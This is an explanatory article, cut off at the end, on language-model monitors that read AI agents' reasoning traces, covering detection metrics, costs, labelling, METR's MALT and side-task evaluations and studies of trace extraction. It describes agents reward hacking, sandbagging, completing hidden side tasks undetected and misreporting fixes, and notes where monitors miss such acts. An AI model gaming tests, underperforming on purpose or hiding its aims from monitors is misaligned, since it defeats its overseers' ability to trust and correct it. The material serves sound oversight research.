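# Prompted, fine-tuned and ensembled language models as reasoning-trace monitors

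## What a reasoning-trace monitor is and how its detection is measured

A reasoning-trace monitor is a language model that reads a record of an AI agent's reasoning and actions and scores how suspicious or harmful they were. The agent is also a language model, and it carries out tasks by using tools to run commands, edit files and send messages. Many current models write out their reasoning before they act or answer, and this text is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. A trajectory, which some researchers call a transcript, consists of the reasoning trace together with the run's instructions, tool calls, tool outputs and messages.

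Researchers want to read the trace because agents often write things there that they leave out of their messages to the user. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) cites misbehaving models that wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage", and gives two reasons to expect more of this. Transformers, the architecture behind nearly all frontier models, can only carry out a long chain of dependent steps if they write down intermediate results, so a plan that takes hard thinking should leave some text in the trace. Models also tend to write out their reasoning when they don't have to. But the paper warns that a trace is an incomplete account of what the model computed, and that further training may make traces harder to read. Incriminating text in a trace is therefore good evidence of misbehaviour, much better than its absence is evidence that the model behaved well.

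A developer who wants a reasoning-trace monitor can prompt an existing model, fine-tune one on labelled examples, or run several and combine their scores. These options differ in price and quality, so it is useful to compare how much misbehaviour each catches for the same money. This comparison requires careful definitions of detection and equal cost.

### From a trajectory to a flag

Three choices define a monitor: its model, its instructions, and the parts of the trajectory it is given. In *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026) write the model and the instructions as a pair, (M, P). Their monitor reads a trajectory, reasons about it, and then gives a whole-number score from 1 to 10. If the monitor refuses or returns nothing usable, they record a score of 5.

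Monitors differ in what they are shown. Storf and colleagues use an action-only monitor, which sees the user messages, tool calls and tool outputs but not the agent's reasoning trace. They remove the trace on the conservative assumption that traces may be illegible, unfaithful or missing in future models. Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on the model Claude Mythos Preview describes two monitors for the agents that its own staff use. Both see the agent's reasoning, but one reads only the text the agent produced, while the other also reads the prompts.

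The phrase "chain-of-thought monitor" can mean a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning or one that reasons before it scores. These are separate properties. Anthropic switched its prompt-reading monitor from scoring immediately to reasoning first, and the monitor could see the agent's trace both before and after the switch.

In an invented example, a company asks a coding agent to repair a billing function that fails its test. The agent tries a correction, but the test still fails. In its reasoning trace, it writes that the rounding error could be in any of three modules, that the test checks only one invoice, and that returning the expected total for that invoice would make the test pass. It adds a line to the function that returns 1,049.99 for invoice 4471. The tests now pass, and the agent tells the user that it has corrected the rounding. The monitor, which is instructed to look for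 deception and sabotage, receives the reasoning trace, the agent's actions and its message to the user. It writes that the agent planned to special-case the test and then described the change as a repair, and it gives a score of 8. The company flags every trajectory that scores 7 or more, so this one goes into a queue for review.

If the reasoning trace is removed, the odd line of code is still there, and a careful monitor might well return an 8 again. But a hard-coded invoice can also be left over from debugging, and the text that showed which explanation was right is gone. A score of 6 would therefore be reasonable too, and nobody would then look at the trajectory. A made-up case cannot show how often this happens, but it does show that a detection figure is hard to interpret without knowing what the monitor was given.

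### What a builder can change

Prompting changes only the model's instructions, not its weights. The instructions can be a single line that requests a suspicion score, or several pages on what to look for, with worked examples. Korbak and colleagues observed in 2025 that earlier work had mostly relied on zero-shot prompting (instructions without worked examples) and on less capable models. Prompting is the natural place to start because it needs no training run, but finding out whether a candidate prompt is an improvement still requires running it on a set of labelled trajectories.

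Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on labelled trajectories. In the billing case, a training example would be the trajectory paired with the correct verdict or score, perhaps with an explanation, and training would adjust the weights to bring the model's output closer to that target. The model may learn distinctions that nobody managed to put into a prompt, but it may also learn accidental features of the training set, such as a phrase that happens to occur in most of the bad examples.

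An ensemble combines the scores of several different monitors, usually by averaging. If three monitors give the billing trajectory 8, 6 and 10, the ensemble gives it 8. Resampling averages several runs of one monitor. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same monitor can return a 7 and then an 8 on the same input. Resampling reduces the effect of this randomness but does not correct a mistake that the monitor makes every time. An ensemble can offset such a mistake if the other monitors do not share it. Both methods multiply the number of model calls.

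The score scale is the easiest of these choices to change, but it limits where a company can set its cut-off. A monitor can return yes or no, a number from 1 to 10, or a number from 0 to 100. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) shows that if some fraction of harmless trajectories receives the highest possible score, every cut-off that flags anything will flag at least that fraction. If 3% of harmless trajectories get a 10 out of 10, for example, no cut-off can give a false positive rate of 1%. Averaging changes the scale too. The mean of three ten-point scores can take 28 different values, so when an ensemble beats a single monitor, part of its advantage may come from finer scores.

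### Thresholds and the curve they trace

The threshold is the score at which a trajectory becomes a flag. Once it is set, two rates describe the monitor's performance:

- true positive rate (also called recall) = bad trajectories flagged ÷ all bad trajectories
- false positive rate = harmless trajectories flagged ÷ all harmless trajectories

*AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test set for language-model monitors, reports the miss rate, which is one minus the true positive rate, and the false alarm rate, which is another name for the false positive rate.

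Lowering the threshold raises both rates or leaves them unchanged. A monitor can catch every bad trajectory by flagging everything, or avoid all false alarms by flagging nothing, so neither rate alone is enough to judge it. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the trade-off by plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold.

Suppose two monitors score the same nine trajectories, four bad and five harmless. Monitor A gives the bad ones 9, 8, 7 and 4 and the harmless ones 7, 5, 3, 2 and 2. Monitor B gives the bad ones 9, 8, 7 and 7 and the harmless ones 8, 5, 3, 2 and 2.

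| Flag scores of | A: bad caught | A: false alarms | B: bad caught | B: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 or more | 1 of 4 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 5 |
| 8 or more | 2 of 4 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 5 |
| 7 or more | 3 of 4 | 1 of 5 | 4 of 4 | 1 of 5 |
| 5 or more | 3 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 5 |
| 4 or more | 4 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 5 |

AUROC is the area under the whole curve. It equals the chance that a random bad trajectory scores higher than a random harmless one, with ties counted as half. Here there are 20 pairs of one bad and one harmless trajectory. Monitor A scores the bad trajectory higher in 17 pairs and ties in one, so its AUROC is 17.5 out of 20, or 0.875. Monitor B also gets 0.875. A perfect monitor would get 1.0, and random guessing would get 0.5. AUROC is the right measure of how well a monitor separates bad trajectories from harmless ones in general, rather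 than at a particular threshold.

Yet the two monitors are not interchangeable. A company that can afford no false alarms catches two bad trajectories with A and only one with B. AUROC hides this because it gives equal weight to every part of the curve, including stretches where half of all harmless work would end up in the queue. Partial AUROC keeps only the part with few false alarms. Storf and colleagues cut the curve at a false positive rate of 0.20 and divide the remaining area by 0.20, so that a perfect monitor scores 1.0. The result is simply the average true positive rate over that stretch. A monitor that scores at random has a true positive rate equal to its false positive rate, which averages 0.10 between 0 and 0.20, and so 0.1 is the score for guessing. On the toy data, A gets 0.625 and B gets 0.375. (A yes/no verdict tends to do badly here, because it offers only one threshold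 and the curve has to climb in a straight line from zero to reach it.)

Partial AUROC is still an average, so it can mislead. If the company tolerates exactly one false alarm in five, B catches all four bad trajectories and A catches three, although A has the better partial AUROC. The cutoff at 0.20 is a convention, which Storf and colleagues call pragmatic. They considered a logarithmic version that gives much more weight to the lowest false positive rates, but found it noisy on small samples and sensitive to a parameter the analyst has to choose.

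These measures all assume that each trajectory is either bad or harmless. When the reference is instead a score, such as a severity from 1 to 10, two other measures are more natural. Spearman correlation measures how closely the monitor's ranking of the trajectories matches the reference ranking. If there are no ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n³ − n), where n is the number of trajectories and d is the difference between a trajectory's two ranks. It ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. Mean absolute error is the average distance between the monitor's score and the reference score.

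A monitor can do well on Spearman correlation and badly on mean absolute error, or the reverse. Suppose the reference scores are 2, 5 and 9. A monitor that returns 1, 2 and 3 has a perfect Spearman correlation but a mean absolute error of 3.3, and with a threshold of 7 it would never flag anything. A monitor that returns 5 for everything has a smaller error, 2.3, but doesn't rank the trajectories at all. Spearman correlation is therefore informative if the plan is to sort trajectories by severity and read from the top, while mean absolute error is informative if the threshold is fixed in advance and the monitor's scores need to match the reference scale. Neither is a substitute for partial AUROC. Spearman correlation, in particular, falls as much when a monitor misorders plainly harmless trajectories as when it makes an equally large ranking error near the top, where the flags are.

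### Why false alarms dominate when misbehaviour is rare

Suppose that a company's agents produce 100,000 trajectories and 1 in 1,000 is bad, so 100 are bad and 99,900 are harmless. A monitor that catches 85% of the bad ones at a false positive rate of 5% produces 85 correct flags and 4,995 false alarms. Fewer than 2% of its flags are correct, and at ten minutes per flag, reviewers need almost 850 hours to check them all.

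Better recall hardly helps. If the monitor caught all 100 bad trajectories at the same false positive rate, its flags would still be right less than 2% of the time. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1%, with recall still at 85%, leaves about 100 false alarms, and 46% of flags are then right. The general formula for precision, the share of flags that are right, shows why:

precision = (b × true positive rate) ÷ (b × true positive rate + (1 − b) × false positive rate)

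Here b is the base rate, the share of all trajectories that are bad. When b is tiny, the false positive rate counts against the monitor at nearly full weight, while the true positive rate counts in its favor at very little weight.

Experiments rarely have realistic base rates. Storf and colleagues, for instance, use equal numbers of scheming and harmless trajectories. On that mix, the same monitor, with a true positive rate of 85% and a false positive rate of 5%, would have a precision of 94%. The popular F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, would drop from 0.89 on the balanced set to 0.03 at the company. This is why *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* treats F1 scores from a benchmark as a poor guide to deployment. True and false positive rates do not depend on the mix, so they carry over better if the company's trajectories resemble those in the experiment, which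 is a big assumption.

The same benchmark paper argues that review capacity, rather than a precision target, sets the operating point in practice. It describes a 2024 set-up in which at most 2% of trajectories could go to expensive human review. This limit covers all flags, including correct ones, but when misbehaviour is rare, nearly every flag is a false alarm, so the limit is effectively a cap on the false positive rate.

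How much a false alarm matters depends on the response to it. Korbak and colleagues mention blocking the agent's output, replacing it with a safer action, or reviewing it in more depth. If the agent only retries the step, a false alarm does little harm, and a monitor that flags too readily can still be useful. False alarms matter more when a person has to spend time reading the trajectory.

### What reviewers inside AI companies do with flags

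Monitoring of agents that work inside AI companies normally ends with a person reading the trajectory. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes the process. Monitors check trajectories after the agent has acted, which is what "offline" means here, and flag suspicious ones. Human reviewers then examine the flags, judge whether the activity is concerning, and decide how to respond. This process doesn't stop the action itself, but it can expose a pattern, so that staff can undo damage, look for similar cases and change the safeguards.

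Researchers read very little of the traffic that the monitors cover. In Anthropic's April 2026 figures, the two monitors flagged 1.2% and 1% of the internal traffic they covered. A second stage discarded 95% of the flags from the prompt-reading monitor, a summarising tool picked out the most worrying of what remained, and researchers read on the order of 50 trajectories a week. By the end of August, Anthropic had extended offline monitoring to most other internal agentic use of its frontier models, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

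*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, estimates from Anthropic's statements that roughly 100,000 transcripts are flagged each week and that people read about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. For OpenAI, the report estimates that reviewers received between 0.001% and 0.01% of internal coding trajectories. Apollo inferred these unaudited figures from what the companies chose to publish, but even a tenfold error would leave most of Anthropic's flags unread by a person.

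Almost all internal traffic is presumably harmless, so a monitor that flags 1% of it has a false positive rate of about 1% at most. Partial AUROC averages over false positive rates from 0 to 20%, and the range from 0 to 1% is only a twentieth of that. A monitor could therefore have a good partial AUROC and still do poorly in the only range that such a company uses.

It also means that the monitor's own true positive rate is higher than the share of bad trajectories the company catches. A bad trajectory has to be in the monitored share of traffic, get flagged and pass the filters, and then a reviewer has to judge it bad. If the rates for these steps were 90%, 85%, 80% and 90%, which are made-up but plausible figures, the company would catch 55% of bad trajectories. Anthropic reports two incidents in which Mythos Preview inadvertently deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The monitor flagged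 both, but neither reached a researcher, probably because the second stage concentrates on high-risk behaviour.

GovAI mainly objects that outsiders cannot work out the end-to-end figure. Companies test their monitors on synthetic attacks, which are trajectories written to contain the kind of harm a misaligned agent might do. According to GovAI, Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these attacks, but not how often the attacks pass the later filters and reach a person. Anthropic did run one small check of this kind. It slipped five test transcripts into a day's traffic and the second stage surfaced four, but five transcripts are too few to establish a rate. GovAI therefore asks companies to publish the share of agent output they monitor, the share of synthetic attacks that reach human review, the share of those that reviewers escalate, and the delay between an attack and its detection.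 *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators inspect the escalation queues and filters directly.

### What a fixed cost includes

Any monitor can be improved by spending more on it, for instance by calling a larger model or by calling the same model ten times. A comparison between ways of building monitors is therefore only fair at a fixed cost per trajectory, which comes to:

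calls × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) + training cost ÷ trajectories read

Providers bill for text by the token, which is a word fragment. The input is the monitor's instructions plus whatever part of the trajectory it sees, so showing it the agent's reasoning trace costs extra. The output is the score and any reasoning the monitor writes first. An ensemble's cost is the total for all calls to its members, each billed at that member's own price.

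If a trajectory and the instructions total 20,000 tokens, the monitor writes 500 tokens, and the provider charges $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, one reading costs 2.25 cents and five cost 11.25 cents. Five averaged readings should therefore be compared with a single reading by a model that costs five times as much, not with one reading by the same model. If fine-tuning costs $2,000, it adds 2 cents per trajectory when spread over 100,000 trajectories, which nearly doubles the cost of a single reading. Over ten million trajectories it adds only 0.02 cents each, so the fine-tuned monitor costs practically the same as a prompted one of the same size. The costs of labelling the training data and of a long prompt search should be spread over the trajectories in the same way.

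The cost of monitoring depends on trajectory length as much as on token price. Storf and colleagues use two synthetic collections with median lengths of about 4,500 and 21,800 tokens, so the same monitor needs nearly five times as much input for a typical trajectory in the second collection. Investigating real incidents can also be expensive. After OpenAI agents attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research reviewed roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* puts the cost of their AI-assisted analysis at about 400,000 dollars.

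This sum excludes reviewers' time, which is accounted for through the false positive rate. Saving a cent per trajectory is probably not worthwhile if the monitor raises twice as many false alarms.

### Where the reference labels come from

Every metric above compares the monitor's output with a reference label, the verdict or score that an experiment treats as correct. The label may come from a check run in the environment, from a person, or from a model with more information than the monitor.

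A check in the environment tests the actual effects of the agent's actions. For the billing function, a script could run the code on a hundred other invoices. Storf and colleagues secretly give some agents a harmful side task, then use a deterministic procedure to check whether the agent completed it. If the task was to sabotage a monitoring function, they run the function and observe the result. The result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, which is a considerable advantage. But such checks only exist for harms that someone anticipated and could write a test for. They also don't settle how to label failed attempts. Storf and colleagues drop every trajectory in which the agent received a side task but didn't complete it, about 49% of those with a side task, although a company would surely want to know about a failed sabotage attempt.

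Human reviewers can assess things that no script can, including intentions and harms that nobody anticipated. But they are slow and they miss things, especially things an agent has tried to conceal. Comparing a monitor with human reviewers can therefore make it look better than it is. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees had independently flagged, but GovAI points out that this is weak evidence if employees only notice the obvious cases. A monitor that missed everything the employees missed could still flag every transcript they flagged.

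Models can produce far more labels than people can, and giving them information that the monitor lacks makes their labels more trustworthy than the monitor's own verdicts. Storf and colleagues call such models privileged verifiers and use them to filter their synthetic data. The verifier reads the same trajectory as the monitor but is also told which attack the agent was instructed to carry out, so it only has to confirm that the trajectory contains the scheming, which is much easier than discovering it. The extra information makes the labeller and monitor less likely to fail on the same cases, although using one model to grade another's judgement is still circular. The information also has to be correct, because a verifier that receives the wrong account of what the agent was trying to do will confirm the wrong thing.

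## Prompted judges on METR's labelled transcripts, with and without the agent's reasoning

In March 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI published *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, in which they prompted one model to look for reward hacking in another model's reasoning trace. An agent hacks its reward when it earns a good score without doing the task the score is supposed to measure, as the billing agent did when it hard-coded an invoice total. The monitor worked much better with the trace than with the agent's actions alone. But Baker and colleagues also found that training an agent against such a monitor can make its reasoning harder to monitor.

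METR had begun using prompted monitors in its evaluations of AI agents. Other researchers had no good way to check how well such monitors worked, because there was no public collection of realistic, reliably labelled agent transcripts. METR released one in October 2025.

### How METR built the dataset

The dataset, MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts), contains 10,919 transcripts of 21 agent models working on 403 software and research tasks. METR groups the tasks, many of which are similar, into 86 families. It concentrated on two kinds of misbehaviour, reward hacking and sandbagging (deliberate underperformance).

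METR found the reward hacking in runs it already had. It looked for anomalous scores, searched for words such as "cheating" and "exploit", and had a model classify transcripts. People then reviewed every candidate. A similar search for sandbagging turned up no clear cases. The closest natural examples were 32 runs in which the agent gave up with plenty of resources left, and these may be entirely innocent.

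To elicit sandbagging, METR wrote system prompts that told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sabotage the task, refuse it, solve only part of it, imitate a weaker model, or decide from features of the task whether to try. METR chose Claude 3.7 Sonnet because Anthropic exposed the model's raw traces, and because DeepSeek-R1 and the Qwen models followed such instructions much less often.

The prompted agents often wrote in their traces that they had been instructed to sabotage the task, which would have made the monitor's job trivial. METR therefore had Claude Sonnet 4 edit the traces, changing "I'm supposed to sabotage this task" to "I want to sabotage this task". METR had the traces from harmless runs edited in the same way, so that signs of editing would not reveal which runs were harmless. A check of a hundred runs found no wrong edits.

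| Transcripts in MALT | Runs | Reviewed by a person |
|---|---|---|
| Natural reward hacking | 98 | yes |
| Other natural behaviour of interest | 73 | yes |
| Prompted sandbagging | 1,505 | yes |
| Harmless | 1,014 | yes |
| Presumed harmless | 8,229 | no |

METR reports 103 examples of reward hacking in 98 runs, because five of the runs have two reward-hacking labels each. It tests monitors only on the reviewed transcripts because it expects about 6% of the unreviewed labels to be wrong. That would be almost 500 transcripts, or five times the number of known reward hacks.

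The reviewed classes differ in agent model and visible reasoning as well as in behaviour. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 produced 988 of the 1,014 harmless runs, while OpenAI's o3 produced 44 of the 98 reward hacks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced all the prompted sandbagging. Nearly all the harmless runs have a visible reasoning trace, but 53 of the reward hacks don't. A prompted monitor has never seen the labels, so it can't learn these associations, and telling the sandbagging monitor which model the agent was made no difference to its performance. But a monitor fine-tuned on MALT could do well on sandbagging just by recognising how Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes.

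### What the prompted monitors caught

METR used simple monitors. It split each transcript into chunks and repeated the first five messages in every chunk, so that the monitor always had the task as context. The monitor received the agent's reasoning trace wherever one was available, and returned a reason and a score from 0 to 10.

METR used one prompt for each kind of misbehaviour. The reward-hacking prompt lists behaviours such as modifying the scoring script or rewriting tests, and exempts approximations that the task allows. The sandbagging prompt covers deliberately poor work, suspicious refusals and giving up early, as well as any reasoning about how hard to try or whether the agent is being tested. It exempts honest failure. METR used the same wording for every monitor model and did not refine it, although Apollo's later tests of prompt components show that wording can matter a good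 deal.

The best monitors reached an AUROC of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. At a false positive rate of 5%, they caught 87% of the reward hacks and 78% of the sandbagging. METR summarises this as 80% to 90%, although the sandbagging figure is slightly below that range. GPT-5 was the best monitor overall, and it ran without its thinking mode. The Claude monitors did rather poorly, and METR suspects that the shared prompt is the cause. The estimates for reward hacking are also noisy. For example, the AUROC for OpenAI's o4-mini could be anywhere from 0.79 to 0.89.

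On 98 reward hacks and 1,014 harmless runs, those rates would mean about 85 hacks caught, 13 missed and 51 false alarms. METR chose 5% because its staff could review roughly that share of runs during an evaluation. That is well above the roughly 1% of traffic that Anthropic's internal monitors flag. METR acknowledges that its monitors could be improved significantly for settings where few false alarms are acceptable.

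In one run, the agent tampered with the clock that the scorer used, but o4-mini gave the run a score of 0 and praised its "valid algorithmic optimizations". In METR's evaluation of GPT-5, the monitors also missed a few obvious reward hacks that staff found by other means. The monitors seldom gave scores between 0 and 10, which leaves few useful places to set a threshold. GPT-5 gave such scores more often than o4-mini did. METR tried asking for several yes/no votes and taking the share of yes votes as the score, but in early tests this was expensive and not meaningfully better than a single score from 0 to 10, and at equal cost it would presumably have been worse.

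These results probably overstate the monitors' performance somewhat, for two reasons. First, MALT contains only the reward hacks that METR's searches could find. A hack that produced a normal score, used none of the keywords and got past the classifier would be missing from the dataset, and might well be harder for a monitor to catch too. Second, METR compared each kind of misbehaviour with harmless runs only. When it added runs with other kinds of misbehaviour, the monitors often flagged those as well, and measured performance fell, especially for reward hacking. The second problem seems less serious in practice, since a reviewer would probably want to see a sabotaged run even if the monitor called it reward hacking.

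Newer monitors still have trouble with such transcripts. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) prompted six off-the-shelf models to detect reward hacking in 5,021 examples from six public datasets, including MALT. Each monitor read the whole transcript and returned a probability from 0 to 100. The best reached an AUROC of 0.962 on the pooled data. But on MALT and TRACE, the two datasets with multi-step tool use, the four strongest monitors that completed the whole test had AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.90, compared with 0.91 to 0.98 on the other datasets.

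These numbers are not comparable with METR's 0.96 because Quan and colleagues used different monitors, pooled MALT with TRACE, counted sabotage as reward hacking, and left out transcripts longer than 32,000 tokens. They also caution that length, tool format, type of misbehaviour and labelling method all vary together across the datasets, so the comparison can't show which of these makes MALT and TRACE harder. Still, their result is a good reason to distrust a high AUROC that comes mostly from short, single-answer examples.

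### What the trace added on MALT

METR ran its monitors again with the reasoning traces hidden. Detection of reward hacking hardly changed, while detection of sandbagging got worse.

This is probably because reward hacking has to happen in the agent's actions. If an agent rewrites the scoring script, the change is there in the code, whether or not the agent discusses it first. But when an agent sandbags, its deliberate wrong answer can be identical to one from an agent that can't do the task, and then a judge can only tell them apart from the reasoning trace.

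It is less clear how much worse the sandbagging monitors got. METR calls access to the trace "key" in its summary, but calls the loss a "slight dip" in its more detailed discussion. Part of the loss is also a matter of definition. Of the 1,505 prompted runs, 268 are labelled "reasoning about the task", which may occur only in the trace. In that case, hiding the trace removes what the monitor is supposed to find.

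Even the rest of the effect may not carry over to natural sandbagging. The traces in MALT come from an agent instructed to underperform, and an editor then rewrote its mentions of those instructions as statements of its own intent. An agent that sandbagged without instructions might never write such a statement. METR says that the prompted examples are often obvious and that some sandbagging is probably undetectable from transcripts. It considers strong performance on MALT neither sufficient nor necessary for detecting real risks.

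The finding on reward hacking is weak for a different reason. Only 45 of the 98 hacks have a visible trace, and if a monitor catches about 87% of those, the margin of error is roughly ten percentage points in either direction. A moderate benefit from the trace could easily go unnoticed in a sample that small, so MALT doesn't overturn the large benefit that Baker and colleagues found.

METR also tested whether monitors still worked on traces that are hard to read. It had a model rewrite the traces in four ways: as summaries of at most half the length, in a vague and terse style, in a mixture of languages, and with a lot of irrelevant musing added. The monitors did about as well as before, which is encouraging because real traces sometimes look like this. But METR told the editing model to preserve the content and, for the vague and padded versions, specifically to keep anything the agent had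 written about how it should perform. The test is therefore evidence that strange style is not a big obstacle, but it doesn't show how well monitors do when a trace leaves the plan out.

### METR's side-task evaluation

In January 2026, METR published early results from SHUSHCAST, an evaluation that measures the value of the trace more directly. An agent gets a main task and a secret side task, and has to complete both without alerting a monitor that is told only about the main task. There are six main tasks, such as looking up the votes cast in an Austrian election, and nine side tasks, such as copying a line of text into a file, solving a maths puzzle or installing a package with a known vulnerability.

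The monitor returns a probability from 0 to 1 that the agent was pursuing something other than its main task. For each agent-monitor pair, METR sets the threshold so that the monitor flags 5% of innocent runs. The reference labels are unusually clean because METR knows which agents had a side task and counts their runs only if they completed it.

For GPT-5 at high reasoning effort, the monitors caught an average of 52% of these runs without the reasoning trace and 80% with it. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rates were 72% and 78%. These figures come from METR's July 2026 correction. METR had originally reported a gap of over 50 percentage points for GPT-5.

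The trace may have helped so much less with Claude for at least two reasons. METR had GPT-5's raw traces but only summaries of Claude's, which may omit the incriminating parts. Monitors also caught Claude most of the time from its actions alone, so there was less room for improvement. The data can't separate these explanations, and the two agents' results cover different sets of runs.

The benefit for GPT-5 is probably real, but the 28-point estimate could be far off. The threshold for each pair depends on about six of 120 innocent runs, and the widest confidence intervals for individual pairs span around 50 points. METR could use only public main tasks when it collected visible traces, and at OpenAI's request it showed those GPT-5 transcripts only to OpenAI monitors. The averages with and without reasoning may therefore not cover exactly the same runs and monitors.

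Without the reasoning trace, GPT-5 as a monitor caught nearly every run with a longer or clearer side task. It tended to miss runs where the agent could do most of the side task in its reasoning and only had to write down a short answer. This fits the sandbagging result on MALT. METR doubts that even a very capable monitor could reasonably catch some of these cases from the actions alone.

Monitor quality also mattered. METR ranks models by time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes successfully 50% of the time. Monitors with longer horizons caught more, and agents with longer horizons evaded detection more often. When traces were hidden, the ratio between the two horizons predicted the outcome fairly well. A company could improve detection by showing its monitor the trace or by paying for a better monitor. METR did not compare the two at equal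 cost per transcript, so it is unclear which is the better use of money.

### More text can hurt a weak monitor

The simplest way a trace can make monitoring worse is by making the transcript too long for the monitor's context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take in at once. In METR's side-task evaluation, 23% of runs were too long for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 8.7% for DeepSeek-R1. METR scored each of these failures as 0, and most involved transcripts with visible traces. On runs that every monitor could process, all monitors caught agents with visible traces more easily than agents with hidden traces, though the two groups' runs were different. Cutting transcripts into chunks, as METR did for MALT, should prevent most of these failures.

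But a trace can also hurt a monitor that has room for it. Quan and colleagues gave three monitors different parts of the same transcripts, and measured the AUROC each time:

| What the monitor saw | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen 3.5 Flash | GPT-5 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 0.779 | 0.977 | 0.816 |
| Reasoning removed | 0.849 | 0.950 | 0.816 |
| Reasoning only | 0.655 | 0.645 | 0.588 |
| Quotes picked by the same monitor | not tested | 0.958 | 0.788 |

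Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, did clearly better without the agent's reasoning. Qwen 3.5 Flash, which is much stronger, did slightly worse without it, and GPT-5 Nano did about the same either way. Qwen3.5-4B was tested on 4,988 examples and the other two on 800, so the table is best read down the columns. Perhaps the small model missed what mattered in the longer text, or accepted the agent's justifications uncritically. We can't tell which from this experiment. The results also pool all six datasets, so the effect on MALT alone could be different.

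This result would suit a company with a small monitor, because removing the trace also gives the monitor less to read. However, removing it would discard the evidence that matters most for detecting sandbagging, which these datasets hardly contain. Alternatively, one model could pick out the relevant passages and another could judge them.

Aether, a research group, tested this approach on transcripts from *CoT Red-Handed*, a 2025 paper by Arnav and colleagues in which agents write short Python programs and also complete a hidden side task. The original monitor, GPT-4.1-mini, sees the code and the reasoning trace, quotes at least five passages from the trace, and gives a suspicion score from 0 to 100. Aether noticed that the monitor often quoted incriminating passages but gave a very low score. METR saw much the same thing in its side-task evaluation, where GPT-4o identified an agent running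 a tool that searches for security holes but judged that this was probably part of the task.

Aether therefore passed the quotes to a second monitor, which produced the final score from only the coding problem and the quotes. With GPT-4.1-mini in both roles, this extract-and-evaluate monitor caught 12.0 percentage points more side tasks than the next-best monitor, at a false positive rate of 1%. The gain was 18.2 points on subtle side tasks, those that an action-only monitor catches less than half the time, and almost zero on the others. With the stronger GPT-4.1 as the second monitor, the gain rose to 27.3 points overall and 38.1 points on subtle tasks.

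The second monitor adds little compute because it reads a handful of quotes instead of the whole transcript. The strongest competing method in the original paper also needs two monitors, one with the trace and one without, and averages their scores. At first sight, then, this is a large improvement for nearly the same compute.

Extraction probably does not account for all of the improvement, though, because Aether also changed the prompt. The second monitor's prompt tells it to look for deviations from the coding problem, describes what scores of 0, 50 and 100 mean, and tells it to use the entire range, not only round numbers. Aether tried a similar change of focus in the single monitor's prompt, which helped a little but fell far short of the two-step version. It does not report testing the new scale on its own, so part of the gain at a false positive rate of 1% may come from finer scores.

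The results of Quan and colleagues add to this doubt. They cite later work by Arike and colleagues in which extraction could outperform reading the full trajectory, but extraction helped neither monitor in their own test, which left the scoring prompt unchanged. Qwen 3.5 Flash's AUROC fell from 0.977 to 0.958 and GPT-5 Nano's from 0.816 to 0.788. When one monitor picks the quotes and another scores them, the second cannot recover a crucial passage that the first left out. With GPT-5 Nano picking the quotes and Qwen 3.5 Flash scoring them, the AUROC was 0.879, much worse than when Qwen 3.5 Flash read everything itself.

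Aether had the same bottleneck. For the two side tasks with the worst results, the extracted quotes often omitted the passages that mentioned the side task. A better extractor raised the gain on subtle tasks from 18.2 to 27.8 points.

The two studies don't directly contradict each other. Quan and colleagues report AUROC over the whole curve, and a method could improve detection at 1% false positives while making the rest of the curve worse. Their transcripts are also more varied than Aether's single-step coding problems, and Aether expected extraction to work less well on long trajectories, where the right quotes are harder to find and harder to judge without context. Extraction doesn't have much support as a general remedy for weak monitors, but it is probably worth testing when the monitor reads a lot of text and tends to treat suspicious passages as harmless.

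### When the trace never mentions the hack

So far, the trace has been useful because agents write down what they are doing. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Yan and Hewitt (2026) studied a situation in which agents mostly don't do this. A reward is misspecified when it reinforces something other than what the prompt asks for. This is hard to avoid because nobody can write a perfect check for every complex task.

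Yan and Hewitt took three open-weight models and trained two versions of each on three tasks. One version, the control, got a reward that matched the stated task, and the other got a reward that contradicted it:

- In the length task, the prompt sets a word limit and the flawed reward pays for exceeding it.
- In the judging task, the model has to compare two answers that people liked equally, and the flawed reward pays for preferring whichever came from Google's Gemini.
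- In the coding task, the flawed reward pays for programs that pass some of the tests but not all.

A simple calculation on the output determines whether the model hacked. The monitor reads the stated task, the prompt and the reasoning trace, but not the output, and gives a yes/no verdict. This is the opposite of an action-only monitor, which sees the model's actions but not its reasoning.

After training, the models with the flawed reward hacked 87% of the time on average, against 5% for the controls. GPT-5.6 Luna, the stronger of two monitors, flagged only 18% of the hacking outputs. Yan and Hewitt also score each monitor by multiplying the share of flawed-reward runs it flags by the share of control runs it doesn't flag. A perfect monitor would score 1, and one that flagged half of all runs at random would score 0.25. GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 0.17. It tells the runs apart no worse than chance,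 but it scores below 0.25 because it flags so few of them. The weaker monitor, GPT-4.1-mini, averaged 0.05.

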